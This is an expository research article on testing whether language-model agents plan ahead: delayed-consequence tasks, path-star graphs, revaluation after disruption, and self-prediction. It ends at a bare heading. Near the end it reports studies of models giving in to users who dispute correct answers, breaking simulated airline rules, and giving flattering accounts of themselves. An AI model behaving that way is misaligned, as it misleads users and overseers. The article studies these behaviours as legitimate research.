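The agent may also make mistakes while writing or carrying out a good plan, and feedback lets it correct some of them. Tracking a changing state without seeing it is itself a long execution task, much like keeping the running total.

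The agent may instead plan only a few steps ahead and then replan from what it sees. It does plan, but it needs feedback because it doesn't plan far ahead.

Success without feedback doesn't prove planning either. An agent that knows the rule for choosing each move in the Tower of Hanoi can write out the entire solution in advance, one move at a time, without considering where the moves lead.

Combining the two tests would remove some of these explanations. Suppose an agent gets the following results on tasks with a full description:

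| Condition | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Plan supplied | 95% | 90% |
| No plan supplied | 80% | 20% |

The 90% success rate with the plan supplied shows that the agent can carry out a correct plan without seeing the results, so execution errors can't explain most of the drop to 20% without the plan. The agent apparently can't work out the whole route in advance, though it usually finds its way when it sees where it is. That would be fairly good evidence against deep planning. To check for shallow planning, testers could show the state only after every second action, then every fifth, then every tenth. If success without the plan fell sharply at some interval while success with the plan stayed high, that interval would roughly indicate how many actions the agent can choose without seeing their results. Some of those actions might still come from habit rather than planning.

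## Does the agent choose well when an early choice pays off much later?

Looking ahead should help most when an early choice takes effect many steps later, so testers can build a task around such a choice. The agent can't undo it, and nothing in the next few steps shows whether it was right. At the time, both options look equally good, or the wrong one looks better. This is the most direct behavioral test of planning, because the agent can't find the right option by judging how things look now.

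In the database migration, for example, the agent might have to choose at command nine between two file formats, A and B, for the copied tables. Later tools convert the tables several times, and each tool accepts one format and produces another. Only B ends up as something the shop's website can read. A wrong choice doesn't become apparent until command 180, when it is too late to copy everything again. But the agent's instructions list every conversion from the start, so it could trace both formats to the end before choosing.

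The instructions must contain everything the agent needs. If they left out one of the conversions, even a perfect planner would have to guess, and a wrong choice wouldn't be evidence against planning.

### Separating length from early choices

Longer tasks tend to have both more steps and more early choices, but testers can vary the two independently. Let N be the number of steps and p the chance of carrying out each one correctly. Let D be the number of early choices between two options, and q the chance of choosing the right one. If these chances are independent and any mistake is fatal,

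success = pᴺ · qᴰ

Three agents would get the following success rates on tasks of 100 steps:

| Agent | p | q | No early choices | Five early choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Planner | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| More reliable guesser | 0.9995 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

The first two agents can be told apart only when the task includes early choices that matter much later. Making the guesser ten times more reliable helps a lot on the task without these choices but hardly at all on the task with them. Even with perfect execution, it would guess all five choices correctly only about 3% of the time.

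Dividing the planner's 0.47 by its 0.61 gives 0.77, which is q⁵, so q is 0.95. This estimate is valid only if the two versions of the task differ only in whether early choices affect later steps. The version where early choices don't matter should therefore contain the same five decisions, but with later steps that work whichever option the agent picks.

Testers can also record the choices directly. If an agent picks the right format and then mistypes a command at step 60, the run fails, but the choice still counts as correct.

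If the wrong option always looks better, an agent that picks the better-looking option will score below chance. But an agent could score well without planning, just by avoiding that option. A good test therefore mixes tasks where the better-looking option is wrong with tasks where it is right.

### Estimating planning depth

Testers can estimate planning depth by keeping the task at 100 steps and increasing the delay between the early choice and its consequence from 5 steps to 10, 20 and then 50. The estimate is the longest delay at which the agent still chooses better than chance.

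The decline may be gradual, because agents make mistakes in their predictions as well as in their actions. Suppose that an agent follows each later step correctly with probability r, and guesses between the two options if it loses track. With a delay of L steps,

q = rᴸ + (1 − rᴸ)/2

If r is 0.95, the agent chooses correctly about 80% of the time at a delay of 10 steps and 54% at 50 steps. If r is 0.995, it still chooses correctly 89% of the time at 50 steps. An agent can therefore plan further ahead just by making fewer mistakes in its lookahead. This matters most for agents that reason in writing, because their lookahead is a long series of written steps. For them, better reliability may be one cause of better planning rather than an alternative to it.

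An agent with a fixed limit can miss a great deal that lies just beyond it. Wang and colleagues consider an agent that adds up the rewards of its next k steps and ignores everything later. They construct a task in which each good choice earns its reward exactly k + 1 steps later. The two options look equal to the agent, and its habit for breaking ties picks the wrong one. If the task has H steps and each reward is worth R, the agent loses at least

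R · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 101 steps with rewards of one point, an agent with k = 4 loses 20 points and an agent with k = 9 loses 10.

*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) makes a similar argument about choosing experiments, where some actions are useful only because they make later ones possible. For any fixed planning horizon, there is a chain of such actions that is one step too long. Passing a test at 50 steps therefore doesn't show that an agent would pass one at 60.

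Testers also need to say how they count steps of lookahead. In one proof by Wang and colleagues, an agent with one step of lookahead considers the reward for the action after its current one. In another, it considers only the reward for its current action. The first agent would avoid a trap that catches the second, although both have k = 1.

### Myopic traps

Wang and colleagues also ran an experiment with delayed consequences, in which agents answered questions by moving through a network of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for instance, an agent would move from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. Many questions took one to four moves. The researchers gave the agent a part of the network that always contained a route to the answer, so missing facts couldn't explain a failure.

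A myopic trap is an action that looks best in the short term but leads to a worse final result. To find traps, the researchers looked for first moves that had some of the highest scores for immediate relevance but made the answer unreachable or the route to it much longer. They kept only questions where a different first move led to the answer.

They then compared four ways of choosing a move. The single-step method takes the move with the highest immediate score. Beam search keeps the eight partial routes with the highest total scores. Simple lookahead simulates each possible move two steps ahead. FLARE, short for "Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation", simulates 16 possible futures of up to three steps and has a language model compare them. It uses the results to revise its estimates of the earlier moves, makes one move, and plans again.

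| Result | Single step | Beam search | Simple lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a trap first | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average position of first mistake | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Reached the answer after a mistake | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |

The researchers also compared single-step choice, beam search and simple lookahead with the first move forced. When that move was correct, all three methods performed equally well, and when it was a trap, all three failed. Because only the early choice changed, this suggests that the methods differed mainly in how they made that choice, not in how well they handled the moves after it. However, the researchers give no numbers for this result, so it is hard to judge how close to equal the methods were.

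Beam search chose traps more often than the single-step method, yet it answered more questions correctly. On the set with the most complex questions from the web, it averaged 63.3% across several models, while the single-step method averaged 59.8%. A better final score therefore doesn't show that an agent has become better at avoiding traps.

The experiment is better evidence about these four methods than about language models. The researchers decided how each agent would choose, so the single-step agent was short-sighted by design. Their default model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, is small and old, and its developers didn't train it to reason at length. A current model might look ahead in its own reasoning without FLARE. The delays were also much shorter than those in a long software job.

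FLARE also helped on ALFWorld's household tasks, where some reasonable-looking actions lead to dead ends, raising an agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. But a policy trained by reinforcement learning and allowed to write out its reasoning before acting reached 77.4%. Wang and colleagues classify that policy as having partial lookahead. Its success could come from written planning, good cached values or both.

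### What the theorem leaves out

Wang and colleagues conclude that stepwise choice is fundamentally unsuited to long tasks. Their main proof starts with any scoring rule that ranks action A above action B, then describes a world where A leads to nothing and B leads to a reward of M points one step later. An agent following the rule takes A and gets nothing, however large M is.

The weakness of this argument is that the world is chosen so that the score fails. In practice, training adjusts an agent's scores to the world it acts in. Good cached values would rank B above A, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that has them. *Capability-Gated Planning* notes that its own result is limited in a similar way, because a learned score, including one from a language model, may already favor actions whose benefits come after the horizon.

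The comparison also unfairly favors the planner. Wang and colleagues prove that a single step of lookahead can be enough to succeed, but they assume that the planner knows exactly where each action leads. If the planner had false beliefs about this, someone could describe a world that defeats it in the same way.

Because good cached values can imitate planning, testers should use tasks where scores learned in training are likely to be wrong.

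### The path-star task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced a task that makes such situations easy to generate. It uses a path-star graph, which has a central node with several arms of equal length. The model reads all the connections in random order, along with the start (the center) and the goal (the end of one arm), and has to write the route between them.

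In a small example, the connections are 8→3, 5→8, 2→9 and 5→2, the start is 5 and the goal is 3. The first move can be to 8 or 2. The model can find that 8 is correct by following each arm outward from 5 or by working back from 3. After that move, each node has at most one outgoing connection, so the model has no more choices to make. The length of the arms sets the delay between the first choice and its payoff.

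With five arms, four nodes on each arm and labels from 0 to 99, there are nearly 10³⁹ possible graphs, too many for a model to store the answers. A model that does well on new graphs must have a general procedure, and that procedure has to take later nodes into account because the arms all look alike near the center. Success here is therefore stronger evidence of lookahead than success on a familiar task.

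Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs of each shape. In ordinary training, a language model predicts each token after seeing all the correct tokens before it. Models trained this way chose the correct first node about 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five, no better than chance.

They blame a shortcut they call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. During training, the model can predict most of the route by looking up the one connection out of the previous node. To check this, they gave trained models a random first node, and most models followed the arm starting there almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

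*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that once a model uses the cheat, it can learn to trace an arm only from predicting the first node. A partly correct procedure doesn't help it predict that node. If tracing takes five operations, and each could be any of ten, only one combination in 100,000 gives the right answer.

The same models easily learned to write the route backward from the goal, where every move is a simple lookup. Their failure therefore came from how they learned the task, not from a basic limit of the network.

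### Better training methods

Researchers have since found several ways to avoid this failure. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict more than one token ahead. Predicting two tokens was enough to reach 100% accuracy on graphs with two arms of five nodes, while models trained the ordinary way stayed at 50%.

Another test used a tree in which the route branches at every node, so the Clever Hans cheat no longer works. Ordinary training began to succeed, but training to predict several tokens still worked better in most settings. In a simplified network, the first layer found the goal and the second found the node before it. The network was working backward from the goal, as the planning agent does when it chooses to turn on the change log.

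Multi-token prediction also has limits. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that it failed on graphs with five arms of length five, while a model trained to predict the order of upcoming tokens was always right. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained a model to predict its own next internal state, and the model reached close to 100% accuracy on every graph shape tested. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) inserted future goals into the training text, and the resulting model could solve graphs with two arms of length ten by writing its own subgoal first.

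These results show that small networks can learn to look ahead on one kind of puzzle, but a large model trained in a similar way may not look ahead when it works on a database.

### How far ahead large models look

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested larger models on the same task but asked only for the first node, which rules out the cheat. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning. A small network trained from scratch looked ahead three steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after extra training on the task, and GPT-5.4 reached seven with worked examples in its prompt.

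These estimates are generous, because Xu and colleagues credited a model with a depth if it did detectably better than chance at that depth with at least one number of arms. They may also be out of date, since Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimate in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year.

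Models trained directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, yet some models trained on shorter problems could then handle up to eight steps. The models could evidently look that far ahead but couldn't learn how from the longer problems alone.

After training on examples that traced the route backward in writing, models solved problems that needed 20 steps of lookahead, the most that Xu and colleagues tried. Written planning still counts as planning, so the seven-step figure isn't a limit on agents that reason in writing before acting. But the researchers taught the models this method, so the result doesn't show that an agent would think to use it in the middle of a job.

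Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, tested models that reason in writing. They define lookahead as the number of rounds of outward search needed to identify the next correct node. Lookahead can be much smaller than the length of the route. For example, it is 1 on a chain with no branches, however long the chain is.

Benchmarks with large graphs can require little lookahead. The hardest graphs in the NLGraph benchmark have at least 26 nodes, but Rameshkumar and colleagues calculate that solving them takes fewer than two steps of lookahead on average. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 99% on them. On new graphs that required between 2 and 800 steps, reasoning models' accuracy fell abruptly once the required lookahead was large enough.

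The models also failed on long chains. A chain, like the version of a task with no early choices, leaves nothing to choose, so these failures must be failures of execution. Execution failures probably also explain part of the drop on branching graphs, in which case the total score there underestimates how far ahead the models can look.

### New problems for frontier models

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 newly generated problems of eight kinds. The models had to write a complete plan for each problem, and a program checked every action. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. Some of the models' plans had more than 200 actions. The older models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested often failed on much shorter plans.

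An agent can solve some problems with delayed consequences without looking ahead. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor to tighten nuts at the far end. Each spanner works only once and the worker can't go back for another, but an agent can succeed by picking up every spanner it passes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved all 45 Spanner problems. They each solved only 15 of the 45 problems in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where no rule this simple is enough.

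The models might also have remembered similar problems from training. Corrêa and colleagues checked this by replacing every meaningful name with random letters. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 157 solved problems to 93, but Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 245 to 231.

This control was imperfect because Gemini's reasoning traces showed that it often recognized four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone. On the four it never recognized, its total fell from 141 to 134. Memories of particular puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success, although it may still have used general methods learned from other puzzles.

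### Controls for shortcuts

A memorized opening move in chess can pay off twenty moves later, even if the player has never worked out why. An agent that turns on a change log from habit benefits in the same way. Scrambling names is a weak control for habit, because the agent may still recognize the situation.

A better control pairs tasks that look the same at the moment of choice but differ in one distant detail. In the migration, testers could swap the last conversion for format A with the last one for format B, which reverses the right choice. An agent acting from habit would choose the same format both times and get exactly one right. If testers give credit only when both choices are right, that agent scores zero and random guessing averages 25%.

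The agent should also see each structure for the first time during the test. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) distinguishes graphs given in a model's prompt from graphs memorized in its weights. A planning test should use only graphs given in the prompt, because a model trained on a fixed graph could memorize the right first move along with the connections.

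Some shortcuts depend on details that testers may not notice. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) found that some small models trained to search graphs were strongly affected by how many connections led into each possible answer. Models that wrote out their reasoning tended to pick a first step with few connections leading in and many leading out. Giving every option the same number of connections removes this clue, and path-star graphs already do this.

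Testers can check for clues they haven't noticed by deleting the information about later steps and running the test again. If the agent still does better than chance, something in the wording or layout reveals the answer. Testers should also make the cautious option wrong half the time, so that an agent can't succeed just by avoiding anything that looks hard to undo.

### Early choices in real work

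*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 502 choices from records of agents doing software engineering and machine-learning research. These choices are messier than those in artificial tasks, which allow better controls. Some came from pairs of attempts at the same task that went in different directions and had different results. Others came from single runs in which an agent abandoned one approach and succeeded with another. The researchers showed a model everything up to the choice, described the two directions, and asked which was better.

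Each question appeared twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counted as correct only if the model was right both times. Guessing would therefore score 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best of 14 models, with 59.7%.

Average accuracy across the models was 62.3% when a decisive fact was visible before the choice, but 21.0% when the evidence appeared only after a local check or more substantial work. Missing information seems a better explanation for the drop than too little lookahead, because even a perfect planner might have to guess if the evidence doesn't exist yet. More reasoning also didn't help GPT-5.6 Sol, whose accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting.

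The choices where the evidence was already available are more useful for studying planning, but they can still contain shortcuts. Pan and colleagues had several models answer each question from the two options alone, then removed the questions that every model got right. A question could therefore stay in the test even if most of the models guessed the answer from the wording.

Making these choices well is only partly related to finishing tasks. Across 11 models, scores on these choices had a correlation of 0.63 with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Measuring the choices separately also reveals differences that the overall success rate doesn't show. The four best models on SWE-bench Verified were within 4 points of each other on that benchmark, but their scores on these choices spanned 10.7 points.

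Pan and colleagues also trained a model on the reasoning of a teacher that already knew which direction had worked. The trained model chose better on new tasks and completed more software jobs. It may have learned to work out consequences, or just which kinds of approach usually turn out well. Changing a distant detail in the new tasks so that the other direction became the right one would help distinguish these explanations.

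## How does the agent react when an intermediate goal is disrupted?

Testers can also change a detail of a much later stage after the agent has started work. Suppose one of the last stages of the database migration loads the copied tables into a search service, and an earlier stage takes two hours to format them for it. Before the formatting begins, the agent reads that the shop has canceled the service. A planning agent should skip the formatting at once, because only the later stage needed it. A stepwise agent should format the tables as usual and change course only when it can't connect to the service.

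A later subgoal can also change, or become unnecessary because somebody else has already achieved it. Unnecessary subgoals make a particularly good test because no error message prompts the agent to reconsider. For example, if a colleague has already loaded the tables, the agent can format and load them again without anything going wrong.

### Measuring the reaction

Suppose an agent has to set up a monthly sales report for the shop's managers, and its instructions list ten steps:

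1. Read the existing code.
2. Read the server's settings.
3. Write a query that adds up the month's sales.
4. Lay out the results as an email attachment.
5. Write the text of the email.
6. Collect the managers' email addresses.
7. Send the report through the shop's mail server.
8. Schedule the report to run every month.
9. Test the whole process.
10. Write instructions for the staff.

At step two, the agent finds a note in the settings that the shop has permanently shut down its mail server. The managers will accept a private web page instead. The agent still needs the query, but steps four to six are now useless.

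Testers can then measure the agent's delay, which is the number of actions it takes between reading the note and leaving the old route. They can also count how many of steps four to six it revises before reaching the obstacle, and how many pointless steps it still carries out, including a failed attempt at step seven.

| Agent | Delay | Earlier steps revised | Pointless steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans to the end | 1 action | 3 of 3 | 0 |
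| Looks two steps ahead | 2 actions | 2 of 3 | 1 |
| Executes stepwise | 5 actions | 0 of 3 | 4 |

The shortest sensible delay is one action, because step three is useful either way. The agent that looks two steps ahead lays out the attachment, then notices the problem at step five. The delay can therefore give a rough estimate of planning depth. All three agents may produce a working report, so a benchmark that scores only the report would rate them equally.

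An agent might also carry on because it doesn't know how to build the web page. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that consistent failure can reflect limited ability rather than a lack of goal-directed behavior, and tests the agent's abilities first. In this test, testers could ask for the web page from the start and keep only the agents that can build it.

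### Revaluation in animals

Psychologists have used revaluation tests for decades. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the others an aversion to the free food. In the test that followed, pressing produced no food, so the rats couldn't learn anything new from the results. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

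A rat that had learned only that pressing is good would have kept pressing, because pressing the lever had never brought it food it disliked. The rats must have connected the lever with that particular food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference.

Habits should produce the opposite result, and rats do tend to keep pressing for devalued food after much longer training. The effect is harder to produce in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts to create such habits in healthy people by overtraining them. Testers therefore shouldn't assume that an agent acts from habit because it has had a lot of practice.

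Edward Tolman studied latent learning, in which an animal learns something before it has a reason to use it. Rats that had explored a maze without reward could quickly find the shortest route to food once it appeared. Cached values couldn't have guided them, since no turn had led to food before. But the rats needn't have planned the route one junction at a time. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models this kind of learning with stored predictions of which places an animal will visit later.

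### Changed rewards and changed routes

Stored predictions fall between cached values and planning, and they can pass one kind of revaluation test but fail another. Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*. A lobby opens onto rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which contains $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which contains $50, so the best first choice is room 2.

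In the reward change, someone who starts in room 3 and walks on to room 5 finds that it now contains 100 dollars. In the route change, room 3 now leads to room 6, and room 4 leads to room 5. After either change, the best first choice is room 1. Nobody walks through room 1 or room 2 again before choosing, so experience can't correct the cached values of those rooms.

An agent with stored predictions estimates the value of a room s as

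V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) · R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the number of times the agent expects to visit room s′ after starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward there. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives a more general version in which later visits can count for less.

In this example, the agent has stored the predictions that room 1 leads to room 5 and room 2 leads to room 6. When the reward in room 5 rises to 100, the agent puts the new number into the formula. Room 1 is now worth 100 and room 2 is worth 50, so the agent correctly switches to room 1 without tracing the route.

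The same agent fails when the doors change. It has learned where rooms 3 and 4 now lead, but it still predicts that room 1 leads to room 5. So it values room 1 at 10 dollars and room 2 at 50, chooses room 2 and gets 10. A planner would trace the new routes from the lobby and choose room 1.

| Agent | Changed reward | Changed route |
|---|---|---|
| Uses cached values | Fails | Fails |
| Uses stored predictions | Succeeds | Fails |
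| Plans | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Changing the route is therefore a clearer test of planning than changing the reward. However, some reward changes also make the stored predictions, M, outdated. M depends on what the agent expects to do later, so it is no longer accurate if a new reward changes the best choice somewhere along the way.

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a similar test on people. Participants first see two sequences of three pictures, each followed by a reward. They then see new sequences that begin with the second picture, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped. Finally, they say which first picture they prefer. People adapt to both changes, but better to swapped rewards, which suggests that they combine planning with stored predictions.

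### The tests in text

Momennejad and colleagues turned these experiments into written prompts in 2023 and gave them to eight language models. GPT-4, then one of the most capable, averaged 0.67 out of 1 when rewards changed and 0.60 when routes changed. It scored 0.21 when a changed reward required a new policy. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57, 0.59 and 0.18 on the same three measures. Scores varied a lot between prompts, so the small differences between changed rewards and changed routes mean little.

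These models are now obsolete, but the experiment has a limitation that would also apply to newer ones. A rat builds up its expectations over many trials, whereas a language model is given the map and the change in a single prompt, so it has no old predictions about these rooms to overcome. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models did better on simple maps because the prompt already spelled out every route, so the models had to change only one step. On densely connected maps, GPT-4 could list the connections correctly and still invent routes that didn't exist.

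A test closer to Adams and Dickinson's original experiment with rats would give an agent experience of a task, then change a later part of it. Schulz and Scheuber propose such an experiment but haven't run it. Language-model agents would learn from rewards which response earns which outcome, with one copy trained briefly and another at length. The researchers would then make one outcome worthless and test the agents without feedback, as Adams and Dickinson did.

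### Interrupting agents at work

Few experiments on language-model agents separate early revision from late repair, but Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) come fairly close in *When Users Change Their Mind*. In 165 web tasks, such as finding a route on a map or managing an online shop, a simulated user interrupted the agent about 60% of the way through to add a requirement, correct a mistake or withdraw a detail. The agent then continued from where it was, with the effects of its earlier actions still in place.

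The measure was the share of tasks an agent completed within k actions of the interruption. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 33% and 38%. Newer models have since replaced both.

Most successes came quickly, but that isn't good evidence of planning. Uninterrupted runs averaged between 11 and 15 actions, so an agent interrupted 60% of the way through usually had about four to six actions left on its old route. Even an agent that followed that route for as long as it could would have had to change it within those few actions.

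When the user withdrew a detail, agents that were never told still completed many of the tasks. Being told mainly helped agents finish sooner. Testers who look only at the final score would therefore miss much of how an agent reacts when a subgoal becomes unnecessary. They would have to count the steps it still spends on that subgoal.

In one failure, an agent was comparing walking and driving times when the user changed the starting point. The agent read the message but left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. An agent can evidently notice a change without working out which earlier actions it has to redo.

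Testers could adapt Zou and colleagues' method to separate the two reactions. Zou and colleagues record a complete run, replay its beginning and insert the message at a chosen point. Testers could insert it much earlier, make it about a subgoal several steps away, and compare the agent's next actions with those in the original run.

Most other work studies recovery after the agent has reached a problem. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) planted false starts in code that a model was writing, such as "0 +" at the beginning of an expression, and checked whether the model could still write correct code. Without written reasoning, the models tested didn't do this reliably. The false starts were already in the code, so the experiment provides little evidence about the models' foresight.

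*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) let agents revise their plans after trying a task. Their success improved substantially after one revision, although the share of steps that perfectly matched human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans written in ordinary language. The agents had apparently learned what would work on the website by exploring it. Revising a plan after an attempt is useful, but a stepwise agent could benefit from it too.

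### What an announcement gives away

Testers usually have to tell the agent about a disruption in words, and the words alone may prompt the right change. In the sales-report task, steps four to six all concern email. An agent that reads "the mail server has shut down" could drop them because they mention email, without considering what they were for.

A better version would include an early step with a less obvious connection to step seven. For example, the agent might shrink the report's charts because the mail server rejects large files. After the note, it should stop shrinking them, but it can't tell this from the words "shrink the charts".

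Testers could also put the same note into two versions of the task. In the first, the agent shrinks the charts for the mail server. In the second, it shrinks them for a web page that managers open on slow connections. The agent should drop the shrinking step only in the first version. An agent that drops its current step whenever it gets bad news would fail the second.

Schulz and Scheuber suggest two further controls for their experiment. The first is to set the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase, without saying that the outcome is now worthless. The second is a "told copy", the same model given a written description of the training instead of the training itself. If the told copy changes its behavior in the same way as the trained agent, reading alone could have produced the result. They still think behavior would settle little, because there are many ways to solve such a simple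 task, and they rely more on changing the agent's network.

Even with these controls, an agent that revises quickly may have first thought about step seven when it read the note. That still counts as internal planning, because a prediction about step seven changed what the agent did at step four. But a quick revision doesn't show that the agent looks ahead when nothing prompts it to.

### Repairs that hide a lack of foresight

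An agent that is very good at recovering from problems may lose so little by carrying on after a disruption that it looks like a planner. Testers can prevent this by ending the run when the agent hits the obstacle, much as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ended a run at the first impossible action. In one of their designs, a second model reviewed each action before the agent took it. A disruption test would have to leave out such a reviewer, because it might supply the foresight that the test is meant to detect in the agent.

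Other scaffolds can make an agent look more stepwise than it is. *PreFlect* (2026) lets an agent replan when progress stalls or a step proves infeasible. *Verify–Backtrack Loop* (2026) checks whether the agent's active goal is still relevant and feasible. A scaffold that checks only the active goal won't examine the mail server until step seven, even if the model could have detected the problem at step two.

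A planner may also have good reasons to carry on. If the pointless steps take a few seconds, working out which ones to skip may not be worth the effort. If the mail server might come back tomorrow, writing the email is sensible. Testers should therefore state in the note that the change is permanent, and make the pointless steps long enough to be worth skipping.

### Planners that don't change course

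Some planners make a plan and then stop checking it. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of agent in a game about finding a coin in a nine-room building. The agents knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms connected. One kind guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned only when a move failed. The other relied only on connections it had already seen.

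Agents that planned all the way succeeded about as often as cautious agents but had far more failed attempts. When they received reliable statistics about the building, they needed about 40% fewer calls to the model than the cautious agents. Huang and colleagues also found that the models treated these statistics almost as facts. An agent that plans all the way may run into more obstacles than a stepwise one because it has committed to a long plan.

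The agents in that game couldn't have known about the obstacles beforehand, whereas agents in a disruption test get that information. But an agent committed to a plan may still ignore it. For example, if it has put steps three to seven into one script, it won't reconsider them while the script runs.

An agent that plans with outdated knowledge can fail in a similar way. Momennejad and colleagues cite earlier work in which MuZero, a program that searches through possible futures using a learned model, failed to adapt when rewards changed. An agent may even have the right information and not act on it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) could often identify the better action from an agent's activations when the agent chose a worse one.

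To detect a committed planner, testers can vary when the news arrives. They could put the note about the mail server in the original instructions in some runs and in the settings file in others:

| Note in the instructions | Note at step two | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Skips steps four to six | Skips steps four to six | The agent works out the consequences whenever it gets the news |
| Skips steps four to six | Carries on to step seven | The agent can work out the consequences but doesn't revise a plan it has started |
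| Carries on to step seven | Carries on to step seven | The agent doesn't look as far as step seven, or doesn't use what it foresees |

The last result could also mean that the agent misunderstood the note. To check this, testers can ask the agent in a separate copy of the run whether the report can still go out by email. If it says no, but keeps collecting email addresses in the original run, it probably understood the note.

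## Can the agent predict its own later actions?

Testers can also copy a run partway through and ask the copy what it will do later. Suppose the agent could point the shop's website at the new database server equally well by changing the website's settings or by redirecting the old server's address. An outsider who reads the record of the run up to command 50 has about an even chance of guessing which method the agent will choose at command 180. If the agent has already settled on one by command 50, a copy made then should predict the choice more accurately than the outsider.

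But an agent can plan and still fail this test. If its plan exists only in its activations, it may be unable to put the plan into words, and training may never have rewarded it for learning how. People have similar limits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews research on whether models know their own inner states, cites classic experiments in which people confidently misidentified the causes of their choices.

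An agent can also pass without planning. Any model trained on many accounts of migrations can predict that the copying comes before the switchover and that the old server shuts down last. A stepwise agent could also work out its answer by simulating the rest of the run one step at a time. That would be lookahead, but the question would have prompted it, so it wouldn't show that the agent looks ahead while it works.

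An agent's accuracy therefore means little until testers compare it with the accuracy of an outsider who has the same information.

### Do models know their own tendencies?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison across nine evaluations of behavior, such as how often a model lies under pressure. They tested twelve model entries: six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. In one evaluation, a model answered questions on many academic subjects, and a user then disputed its correct answers. The model had to predict how often it would give in on each subject. Blandfort and Pawar scored such predictions by their correlation with the rates they measured:

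| Prediction | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, after seeing its measured rates in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, after seeing the exact test items | 0.35 |
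| Average measured behavior of the other models | 0.53 |

Predictions improved when the predictor saw the test items, but not when it was predicting its own behavior. The 95% interval for the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 runs from −0.10 to 0.03, so the two are about equally good. The models' answers about themselves also correlated almost as strongly with other models' behavior (0.25) as with their own (0.27), so they seem to have described AI assistants in general.

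The models did differ from one another, so there was something for them to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior was specific to that model as

1 − (r/c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's behavior and the average behavior of the other models, and c is the highest correlation possible given measurement noise. For example, if r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the variation is specific to the model. The estimated share ranged from about 4% for knowledge of academic subjects to about 97% for breaking a simulated airline's customer service rules. Even on the airline task, the correlation between models' predictions and their own behavior was only 0.11.

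But the model saw only the opening state of each run on the airline task and the three other agentic evaluations. It may have done badly because it couldn't predict what the simulated customer would say, rather than because it couldn't predict how it would respond.

The study also has a more basic limitation as a test of planning, because its questions were about rates over many runs and a plan concerns a single run. Blandfort and Pawar suspect that a model doesn't represent such rates while it produces a single answer. An agent could be able to predict how it will handle the switchover in this migration but unable to estimate how often it chooses that method in general.

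Models also gave flattering answers about themselves. When they had only a description of the situation, they predicted rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Testers should therefore ask about choices where neither option looks better, such as the two ways of switching to the new server.

### Predicting one's own words

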